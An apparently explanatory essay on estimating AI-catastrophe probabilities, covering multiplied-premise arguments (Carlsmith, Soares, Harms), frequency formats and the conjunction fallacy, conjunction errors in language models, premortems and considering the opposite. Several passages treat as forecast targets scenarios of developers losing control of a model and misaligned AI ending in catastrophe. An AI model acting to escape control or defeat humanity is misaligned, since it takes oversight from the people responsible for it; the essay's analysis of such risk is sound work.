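Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's figure lies between them. Soares's own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

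He then tried the six-premise version and got about 69%, as he had expected. Although he was on guard against the fallacy, just answering more questions lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. These are only one person's quick guesses, but they are a rare case of someone judging the same risk at two levels of detail.

Soares also showed that the method can produce alarming numbers as easily as comforting ones. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares recommends building a chain for each side and then trying to reconcile them, which he says Carlsmith's alternative versions never did. They turned the case for survival into a list of ways to escape, any one of which would be enough.

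In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, which is the same weakness critics see in multiplying the steps to a catastrophe. He also argued that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as that a particular person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. In his view, a good breakdown has exactly as many steps as the claim requires. If one underlying fact links several steps, it should become a step itself. In Silver's case, that fact might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

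Missing paths alone can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith doubted that they accounted for more than half of the total risk, and even if they accounted for half, his 5% would become only 10%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about the premises. In the three-premise version, Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second, and almost five times for the third, that badly aligned systems in use will end in catastrophe. Soares expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with the coronavirus, while Carlsmith thought that an AI disaster that killed millions could lead to research bans.

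The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute can only be about the inputs and about which outcome the product describes. Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that 20% is wrong or that 95% is right. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the name seems to condemn breaking a forecast into stages, as well as the mistakes people make when they do it. One of them quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project who recalled that the best forecasters there multiplied stages all the time.

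### What other people's estimates show

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ran from far below 0.001% to more than 77%. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, with positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. A general belief, such as that technology advances in sudden jumps, could raise several answers at once, and a reviewer might easily forget to revise that belief when imagining that an earlier premise had come true.

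This is weak evidence for the fallacy. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and some of them skipped premises. The correlations also describe differences between people, so they could appear even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly.

Comparing each person's product with the same person's direct estimate would be more useful. Most of the reviewers' overall figures matched their products. An exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In his review, he worried about the fallacy. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

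There is similar, tentative evidence from a larger group. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the probabilities that superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave the same six premises when the company Good Judgment asked them. Their probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their median probability that all six were true was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the separate premises gives only about 0.2%.

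The fivefold gap is consistent with multiplying giving answers that are too low. But each premise's median can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's beliefs. The gap also does not show that 1% is the more accurate figure.

### Ten steps to AGI and five steps to disaster

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a still longer chain to argue that AI able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less was very unlikely to arrive within 20 years. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, including those for suitable algorithms, cheap robots and a huge increase in chip production, and got a more extreme result, 0.4%. None of the ten was below 16%, and their geometric mean was about 58%. Even ten steps at 90% would have given only 35%.

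Five of the ten steps required that progress not be derailed by regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, a pandemic or a severe depression. The probabilities given for these steps were 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95%. Each seems moderate by itself, but together they cut the result to 38% of what it would otherwise have been. A reader should ask whether such an event would prevent the outcome until after 2043 or only delay it for a year or two.

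The definition also matters because it covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work, which makes robots close to a true requirement. An AI that automated most research and office work without robots would not meet it, although it could change the world a great deal. The 0.4% is therefore little evidence about less demanding outcomes. The conditional probabilities are also open to doubt, since an AI that learned faster than humans might help to design the robots and chips.

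The argument revived after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better methods make them safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%).
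- People shut them down after a near miss (60%).
- The systems can't defeat humanity even if they try (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger called even this risk insane and wanted the world to do much more about it. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it, because he had assumed at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. He also thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who wins the early contests will probably win the later ones, while a badly aligned AI doesn't guarantee that everyone dies.

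Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying "I am conditioning" does not mean one has done it. He objected especially to the blogger taking a broad outside view of each step. Harms wrote that someone using this method could ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, answer 99% every time, and arrive at a 63% chance of destruction. He also named paths that the five stages leave out, such as a gradual loss of human influence. The blogger had considered deliberate misuse separately and given it 8%.

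Harms's most concrete complaint was that the second and third escapes overlap. If ordinary training has failed, then AI is harder to align than the blogger expected, and some of the reasons for trusting better methods should look weaker. Suppose that this lowers the third figure from 70% to 40%, and that if both escapes have failed, a good reaction to a near miss is also less likely, so the fourth falls from 60% to 40%. The chance of disaster then rises from 2.6% to 7.8%. Whether the figures should fall that far depends on facts about AI and governments, so the blogger could accept everything Harms says about conditioning and still defend his original numbers.

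## Do frequency formats stop people from overrating a detailed outcome?

A frequency format replaces "how probable" with "how many out of 100", so a reader can count cases instead of multiplying probabilities, as in the table of 1,000 futures. In many experiments, this change made the conjunction fallacy much rarer, but mainly when people saw a combination of events alongside one of those events. Someone reading a single finished scenario usually lacks that comparison.

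### The same question in two formats

Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that a frequency format made students less likely to overrate a detailed outcome. They told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked them to estimate what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it was part of the first. Another 117 students read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many of the 100 belonged to each group. Of these students, 25% made the same error.

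Asking an extra question helped almost as much as switching from percentages to counts. When Tversky and Kahneman kept the percentages but first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. With both changes, the error rate was 11%.

For the four-step AI scenario, the two formats might look like this:

- **Probability:** How probable is it that developers lose control of the model? How probable is it that a rival steals the model and developers lose control of it?
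- **Frequency:** Of 100 futures that fit what you know, in how many do developers lose control of the model? In how many does a rival steal it and developers lose control of it?

Later experiments found larger effects. In 1988, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler compared the formats on seven problems and found average error rates of 73% with probabilities and 23% with frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave students the Linda problem. When the students ranked the statements by probability, 21 of 24 (88%) rated the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. When other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, 3 of 23 (13%) made the same error, and in another of their studies none of 20 did.

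These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of counting, because the students who judged probabilities usually ranked the statements, while those who judged frequencies wrote down numbers. People make fewer conjunction errors when they estimate than when they rank, even if they are estimating probabilities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 points of the usual 70-percentage-point gap in Linda results to the switch from ranking to estimating. A 1995 study found only a small difference, with error rates of 85% for probabilities and 81% for frequencies, although it may have asked for percentages instead of counts.

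### Why counting might help

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people handle counts better than probabilities because they learn about the world one case at a time and evolved to reason about how often things happen. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts merely make it easier to see that one group lies inside another, which psychologists now call the nested-sets explanation. A student who pictures 100 men can see that the men over 55 who have had heart attacks are part of the larger group of men who have had heart attacks.

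Hertwig and Gigerenzer offered another explanation, that "probability" can also mean plausibility in ordinary speech. They asked 18 people to explain the word as it appeared in the Linda problem, and only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Another 20 people explained "frequency", and 54 of their 55 explanations were about number. Many people who choose the feminist bank teller may therefore be judging how well the description fits her.

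If so, letting people express that judgment separately should help. In one experiment, students who rated how typical Linda was of each category before ranking the statements by probability had an error rate of 59%, compared with 88% for students who only ranked them. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. A reader could similarly rate how convincing a scenario is before judging how likely it is, though this experiment tested only the Linda problem.

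A medical problem offers some evidence for the nested-sets explanation. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, because there are about 50 false alarms for each real case. Most people guess far too high. When the problem was stated in counts, 76% of people got it right, as Jason Collins notes in his blog post *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But people did about as well with a version by other researchers that used chances and still made the groups easy to see. In another experiment, counts lost their advantage when people had a diagram showing the groups.

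### Separating the count from the group

In earlier studies of the Linda problem, the frequency questions also mentioned a group of women, such as 100 women like Linda, while the probability questions didn't. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, varied the question format and the mention of a group separately. In their fourth experiment, 193 students each received one of six versions of the problem. The table gives the percentage who made a conjunction error.

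| | Ranked by probability | Estimated probability | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mentions 100 women like Linda | 74% | 33% | 31% |
| Question gives no such number | 71% | 68% | 60% |

Mentioning the 100 women halved the error rate for both kinds of estimate. With the group mentioned, asking for counts worked no better than asking for probabilities, which favors the nested-sets explanation. A further experiment with groups of 50, 100 or 279 women gave the same result, with error rates of 42% for frequencies and 41% for probabilities.

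The layout of the answer also affected the error rate. When students filled in two blanks, one for the number of women and one for the total, 36% made the error. With an ordinary frequency question about the same 100 women, 56% did. Writing the total each time probably reminded them that all their answers referred to the same group.

This may explain an apparent conflict with Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who left out the size of the group in one version of their frequency question and still found an error rate of only 16%. Their answer sheet also had a blank for the total. In another version, they described a group of 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, chosen at random from the group, was a bank teller. The error rate was 67%, about double the rate Neace and colleagues found when they asked about "a randomly chosen woman". Perhaps naming an individual shifts readers' attention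 from the group back to her personality.

The format did not seem to teach people the conjunction rule. In one experiment, Neace and colleagues asked 108 students to explain their answers afterward. Fifteen described reasoning about how the groups overlapped, and only two of those had received the frequency question. People may not remember their reasoning accurately, but this gives little reason to expect that answering one frequency question will keep a reader from overrating the next detailed story.

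All of these experiments measured coherence, not accuracy, because nobody knows how many women like Linda are bank tellers.

### When people see only one version

Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1996 that counts help people notice the rule only when they can compare the two groups. They described 1,000 women like Linda to Stanford students. When 36 students estimated both how many of the women were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups of students each estimated only one of these numbers, the estimates were significantly higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

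Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this reply to claiming that a drug trial can't show which of two drugs works better because no patient took both. Collins agrees with them, and their argument seems stronger for a reader of scenarios, who, like the people in those groups, sees only one version.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised a different objection. The phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either one, just as "friends and colleagues" can include colleagues who are not friends. In his test in Munich, students estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the second phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the effect disappeared and the average was 125.

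Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each person judged only one of the descriptions being compared. Hertwig expected the phrase "and are" to remove the effect by ruling out the "either one" reading, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

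The experiments also differed in their filler items, extra categories for people to judge. The first had one (high school teachers), the second had none, and the third had five, which people ranked along with the main item before estimating. The table shows the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

| Description | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
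| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Frequency questions did not remove the error by themselves. With filler items, people gave higher estimates for the combination than for one of its parts, even when the wording was clear. Without filler items, the error disappeared when the question used "and are" or "who are" but remained when it used "and". Neither man had predicted this pattern.

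Kahneman and Hertwig both accepted that filler items lead people to compare categories, but they disagreed about the effect of that comparison. Kahneman thought it encourages people to judge by resemblance, while someone who sees only one phrase has time to notice that "and are" narrows the group. Hertwig pointed out that the five filler items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 and left the estimate for the "and are" combination almost unchanged. In his view, a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different filler items.

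The replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021), found the effect for Linda but not for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues published their plan before collecting data and tested both "and" and "and are". They found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" causes the effect, which supports Kahneman on the wording. The result for James matches the first of the 2001 experiments, in which his description also produced no effect. Counting therefore doesn't reliably stop someone who sees only the detailed version from overrating it, but how much they overrate it depends on the story.

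### Counting futures that happen only once

The 100 men in a health survey are real people whose records a researcher could check, but nobody can observe "100 worlds like ours." If those worlds matched ours in every detail, they might all turn out the same way. The phrase makes sense only if the imagined worlds differ in things the reader doesn't know, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, and if she includes more of the kinds of world she thinks are more likely. When she then says that developers lose control in 11 of the 100, she is stating an 11% degree of belief, and the count adds no evidence for it.

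Some statisticians think probability applies only to repeated events, and Gigerenzer used this view to argue that a judgment about one person, such as Linda, can't break the laws of probability. Kahneman and Tversky disagreed. Numerical forecasts of unprecedented events are meaningful only if some version of their view is right. Asking a reader to count imagined worlds doesn't avoid the dispute, because her beliefs still determine how many worlds of each kind she includes.

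Imagined futures have the structure that the nested-sets explanation relies on. Every future in which a rival steals the model and developers lose control of it is also a future in which developers lose control. If frequency formats work by helping people see this, they should also help with AI scenarios, but they may not if people need experience of real cases.

The closest evidence comes from Hertwig and Gigerenzer's problem about the tennis player Boris Becker, based on an older one in which a champion might lose the first set of a final but still win the match. In their study, 14 of 24 students (58%) broke the conjunction rule when the problem used probabilities, compared with 2 of 23 (9%) when it used frequencies. But tennis players play many matches, so students could easily imagine a series of them. None of these experiments asked people to count versions of an unprecedented future.

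A questioner who tries this should supply the number of futures. In the fourth experiment by Neace and colleagues, hardly anyone who received a frequency question without a number made one up. One student used a census figure, and another remarked that a number would have been useful. A hundred futures may be too few for a long story. A reader who gives the full story a 0.4% chance would have to answer either zero or one. With 1,000 futures, she could answer four.

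Some forecasts contain many predictions, so a reader can estimate how many will come true. In experiments on overconfidence, people answered general knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. Their average confidence was higher than the share they got right. But when Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked how many of 50 answers were correct, the overconfidence disappeared, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that such estimates are often too low. Estimating how many of a scenario's 50 dated predictions will come true might likewise improve a reader's calibration, but an answer of 30 would not show how likely the main outcome is.

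### Counts can cause alarm

The format can change how people react to a risk even when the number is the same. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, and 21% refused. In follow-up work, people who read the count imagined violent patients, while those who read the percentage imagined one person who would probably harm nobody.

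People can also pay too much attention to the number of victims and too little to the total. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, almost twice the rate.

Both results are relevant to the advice to count futures. "Developers lose control in 110 of 1,000 futures" may sound worse than "11 in 100", and either may sound worse than "11%". A reader comparing several outcomes should use the same total for all of them. Even then, a frequency format could make her estimates more coherent but also frighten her more. The extra fear might be useful if she had been complacent about the risk, but the experiments with clinicians don't show which group made better decisions.

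### Conjunction errors in language models

Language models make conjunction errors too, although newer ones often make fewer than people do. In the study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5's violation rate was 18.8%, compared with 58.5% for people. Tests from late 2026 suggest that the way a user asks still affects how often models make these errors.

For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. Each sketch came with a statement that fit the character and a less likely one, such as that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck. Language models estimated the probability of each statement, of both together and of at least one of them, either in four independent conversations or in one reply.

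Jhang measured how far the probability of the combination exceeded that of its less likely part. Asking the questions together lowered this figure by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. These improvements were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They are also averages, so they don't show that the models broke the rule less often. When the questions were separate, Sonnet and one Gemini setting already rated the combination less probable than the part on average. Still, a user who wants a model's opinion of a scenario loses little by asking about the full story and the main outcome in the same prompt, and can then check the two numbers against each other.

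A good result on the Linda problem may not carry over to new stories. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns quick choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev was right in all 500 answers to a version based on the classic problem and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version, where its average confidence was about 95%. Jev may have learned the famous example without learning the rule behind it, although the experiment can't prove that.

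The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 answers, of which 54% were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It chose correctly 40% of the time when the combination came first in the list of answers and 52% of the time when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

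## Does a premortem make people less overconfident?

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. This is meant to bring to mind reasons for failure that they had neglected, and it requires no arithmetic. In several experiments, premortems made people less confident that their plans or predictions would succeed. There is much less evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

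### The procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) explains that projects often fail because people with doubts keep quiet during planning. The steps below come from *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout that summarizes an earlier book of his.

1. The team members make sure they know the plan, then set aside about an hour.
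2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing failure. The ball doesn't show why.
3. Each person spends three minutes writing down every possible reason for the failure.
4. People take turns reading out one reason at a time until a facilitator has recorded them all.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying problems and schedules another meeting about the rest.
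6. Someone brings out the list every three or four months, so that the team notices early signs of trouble.

The second step is the main difference from an ordinary review. Klein thinks people who ask what might go wrong still assume the plan will work, which limits what they look for. Announcing the failure also makes it acceptable to voice doubts. In one of his examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent at a long earlier meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

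For a forecast, the equivalent question would be "It is 2030 and this scenario did not happen. Why?" This is too easy to answer for the four-step AI scenario. A reader who gives the full story a 3% chance already expects it to fail 97 times out of 100, and "nobody stole the model" is enough to explain the failure. But that answer is a poor reason to doubt the main outcome, which doesn't require a theft, so the main outcome needs its own question, such as "It is 2035 and no developer has lost control of a model. Why?"

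Assuming failure also pushes the reader in only one direction. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used a more balanced version with language models. They had the models assume that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low. A human reader could do the same by first explaining why nobody lost control, then explaining how somebody did even though the rest of the story was wrong.

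Reber and colleagues tested whether models could predict which factual questions their forecasts would disagree about. The predicted questions matched the real disagreements less often than randomly shuffled lists would have. The researchers combined answers to several prompts, so this result provides little evidence about the premortem prompt alone. But it suggests that a list of reasons written in advance can miss the considerations that later drive a forecast.

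### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites one piece of research, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied how people explain events, varying whether an event was certain and whether it was in the past or the future. Prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened, changes both.

Certainty mattered more than timing. When an event was certain, people wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. The forecasting question may therefore get most of its effect from "this scenario did not happen" and little from "it is 2030."

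According to Klein, this research showed that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that the figure refers to the number of reasons people gave, and that the researchers did not assess their quality. Reasons for an imaginary event can't be checked against a real cause.

Some later writers have made the claim even stronger. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients quit smoking, credits the 1989 research with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future *outcomes*. The researchers did not measure that accuracy. Someone who thinks of 13 reasons for a failure instead of 10 may still not have found a correct one, and even a correct reason doesn't show how likely the failure is.

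Better evidence about correct reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it would explode when it got close to its target. The experiment compared ordinary brainstorming with the premortem.

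The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior faculty could check which teams had foreseen the rare and damaging problems that the project's own planners had missed. The premortem teams were better at foreseeing these problems, and they also found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. The experiment tested whether people think of the right dangers, although it drew those dangers from a single project. It did not test how well people judged the probability of those dangers.

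### What happens to confidence

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students who listed only cons were also looking for weaknesses, so the extra effect probably came from assuming that the plan had failed.

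When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, which had also lost the most and so had more to regain. A plan with its faults repaired may deserve more confidence, but people may also feel reassured just because they have written something down. The experiment measured how the students felt about the plan, so we can't tell whether the drop or the recovery was justified.

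Imagining the future in general does not seem to have the same effect. *Premortem*, a 2020 poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports an experiment in which 53 students imagined an email from their university that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. One group then imagined that it had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. When they rated the plan again, confidence had fallen more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two. The group that imagined success did not differ from the group that did the unrelated task.

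A second experiment with 43 students compared individual premortems with group ones. Keysor and her coauthors expected groups to lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for someone reading a scenario alone, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with so few students.

Other experiments at the same university, Michigan Tech, compared the premortem with imagining a worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan. Evaluating an unfamiliar plan is closer to reading a stranger's scenario, but the researchers were again counting reasons.

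The largest set of studies, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found an unwanted side effect. It included three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or set a target for solving anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

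The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. Gandhi and her coauthors call this a self-serving bias. The evidence of bias is that people explained imagined failures and imagined successes differently. Blaming luck is not always a mistake, because luck does decide many games.

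Participants could also act to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction, but the groups did not differ in how often they did so. A premortem may therefore make a forecaster less confident without prompting her to look for more evidence or revise her numbers. The findings cover only confidence, reasons and actions, although accuracy could have been measured for the basketball and football predictions, which had definite results.

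### Do people perform better afterward?

Some studies have looked at how teams perform after a premortem. *Premortem light* (2016) describes a test of a shortened version with 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Tech. Small teams completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using the premortem for half of them and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans, committed fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer overall. In the completed experiment, with 52 cadets, teams using the premortem also committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation.

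These results are more useful than confidence ratings because the researchers observed what the cadets did. But the cadets could change their plans before acting on them, and making fewer errors in a field exercise is different from correctly estimating the chance of success.

People don't always act on the problems they find in a premortem. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of about 18 reasons their games might fail and 17 ways to prevent those failures. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, for example because they had too many levels, but few teams simplified their designs.

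### From one's own plan to someone else's scenario

Lowering a forecaster's confidence can make her forecasts better or worse. Suppose she gives each of ten events a 60% chance, and a premortem on each one lowers her estimates to 50%. If five of the events happen, her Brier score improves slightly, from 0.26 to 0.25. If seven happen, her score worsens from 0.22 to 0.25. Researchers who measured only confidence would count the premortem as a success in both cases.

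Direct evidence on accuracy is scarce, and some of it comes from language models. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, a premortem instruction improved the models' Brier score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. Asking for pros and cons had nearly the same effect. The models' forecasts were on average about 15 percentage points away from 50% with the premortem instruction and 13 without it, so the premortem did not make them more cautious. These results don't show how a premortem affects people, but they give little reason to assume that it improves forecasts.

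The case for using premortems on one's own plans is stronger. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) explain that people often overestimate their chances of success in a new undertaking because they focus on evidence for the conclusion they prefer. Their example of a premortem is someone buying a house in 2015 who imagines it is 2035 and asks why the house has lost value. They write that this should in principle reduce excessive optimism, but that more research is needed.

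Unlike the house buyer, someone reading a stranger's AI scenario has no stake in the writer's plan and may already be skeptical of it. She also has no boss whose disapproval keeps her quiet, so she gets little of the social benefit that Klein emphasizes. Klein's software team already knew about the slow algorithm and needed only an excuse to mention it, but an ordinary reader may not know what could stop an AI lab from automating its research.

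The tendency to blame outside causes may also matter less for readers, who have no personal failure to excuse. But a writer doing a premortem on her own scenario might blame its imagined failure on an unexpected war that delayed everything, and never consider that she had misjudged how quickly AI research could speed up.

Readers may also want a forecast of disaster to be wrong. A premortem directs a planner's attention to possibilities the planner would rather avoid. But a reader who does a premortem on a forecast that developers will lose control of an AI model has to explain why the forecast failed, which is the outcome she hopes for. If she was already inclined to dismiss the danger, the exercise could give her more reasons to do so.

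## Does listing the ways a scenario could fail correct its readers?

A reader can ask herself why her current judgment of a scenario might be wrong. Unlike a premortem, this doesn't require her to imagine that the scenario has already failed. Psychologists call the instruction "consider the opposite", and it has reduced overconfidence and other biases in several experiments. But those experiments mostly concerned trivia, sports and invented cases. The results are also less encouraging when someone else supplies the objections.

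### Why an appeal to fairness is not enough

Telling people to be fair doesn't tell them how. A reader who finds a scenario convincing probably thinks she is already judging it fairly. Asking her for a reason the scenario might be wrong gives her a specific task.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This was true whether the researchers told participants explicitly to consider the opposite or used materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

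Stronger motivation may sometimes be enough to prevent bias. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people showed no bias in assessing evidence when they expected to justify their judgments to others and have them compared with an expert panel's. Someone reading a scenario at home doesn't expect to have to do this.

### Reasons for and against an answer

The best evidence that this method improves calibration comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants answered two-choice general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. For a second set of ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer.

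On the ordinary questions, the 68 people in the analysis were 72% confident on average and got 63% right. When they listed reasons, they were 70% confident and got 67% right, so their overconfidence fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues measured calibration by the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the share of answers they got right, so a lower score means better calibration.

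| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without and with reasons (percentage points) | Calibration score without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Only the improvement in calibration from contradicting reasons was statistically significant. Supporting reasons made almost no difference, probably because people think of them anyway. That result also suggests that extra effort did not cause the improvement. But the calibration score improved by the same amount, falling 0.006, when people wrote one reason of each kind as when they wrote only contradicting reasons, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contradicting one.

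Many people found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons.

Even people who wrote good objections did not seem to take the strength of those objections into account. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the combined strength of the reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56) but was almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Listing objections apparently made people less confident in general, but not especially so about the answers with the strongest objections. A reader who lists objections to a scenario may likewise lower her estimate by about the same amount whether an objection is decisive or trivial.

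### Does the alternative have to be the exact opposite?

A trivia question with two answers leaves only one alternative to consider, but a scenario can fail in many ways. Hirt and Markman tested whether considering alternatives other than the direct opposite also reduces bias. They started from the known tendency of people to think an outcome is more likely after explaining how it could happen. A scenario gives its readers such an explanation ready-made.

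In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose test answers showed no link between risk-taking and job performance. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and performance. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. When students explained two different relationships, their average estimates were all between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they had explained, so adding an explanation for no relationship worked as well as adding one for the opposite relationship.

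In the second study, 548 students judged an upcoming football game. Explaining two versions of the same result, such as a narrow win and an easy win for the same team, was enough to reduce their bias.

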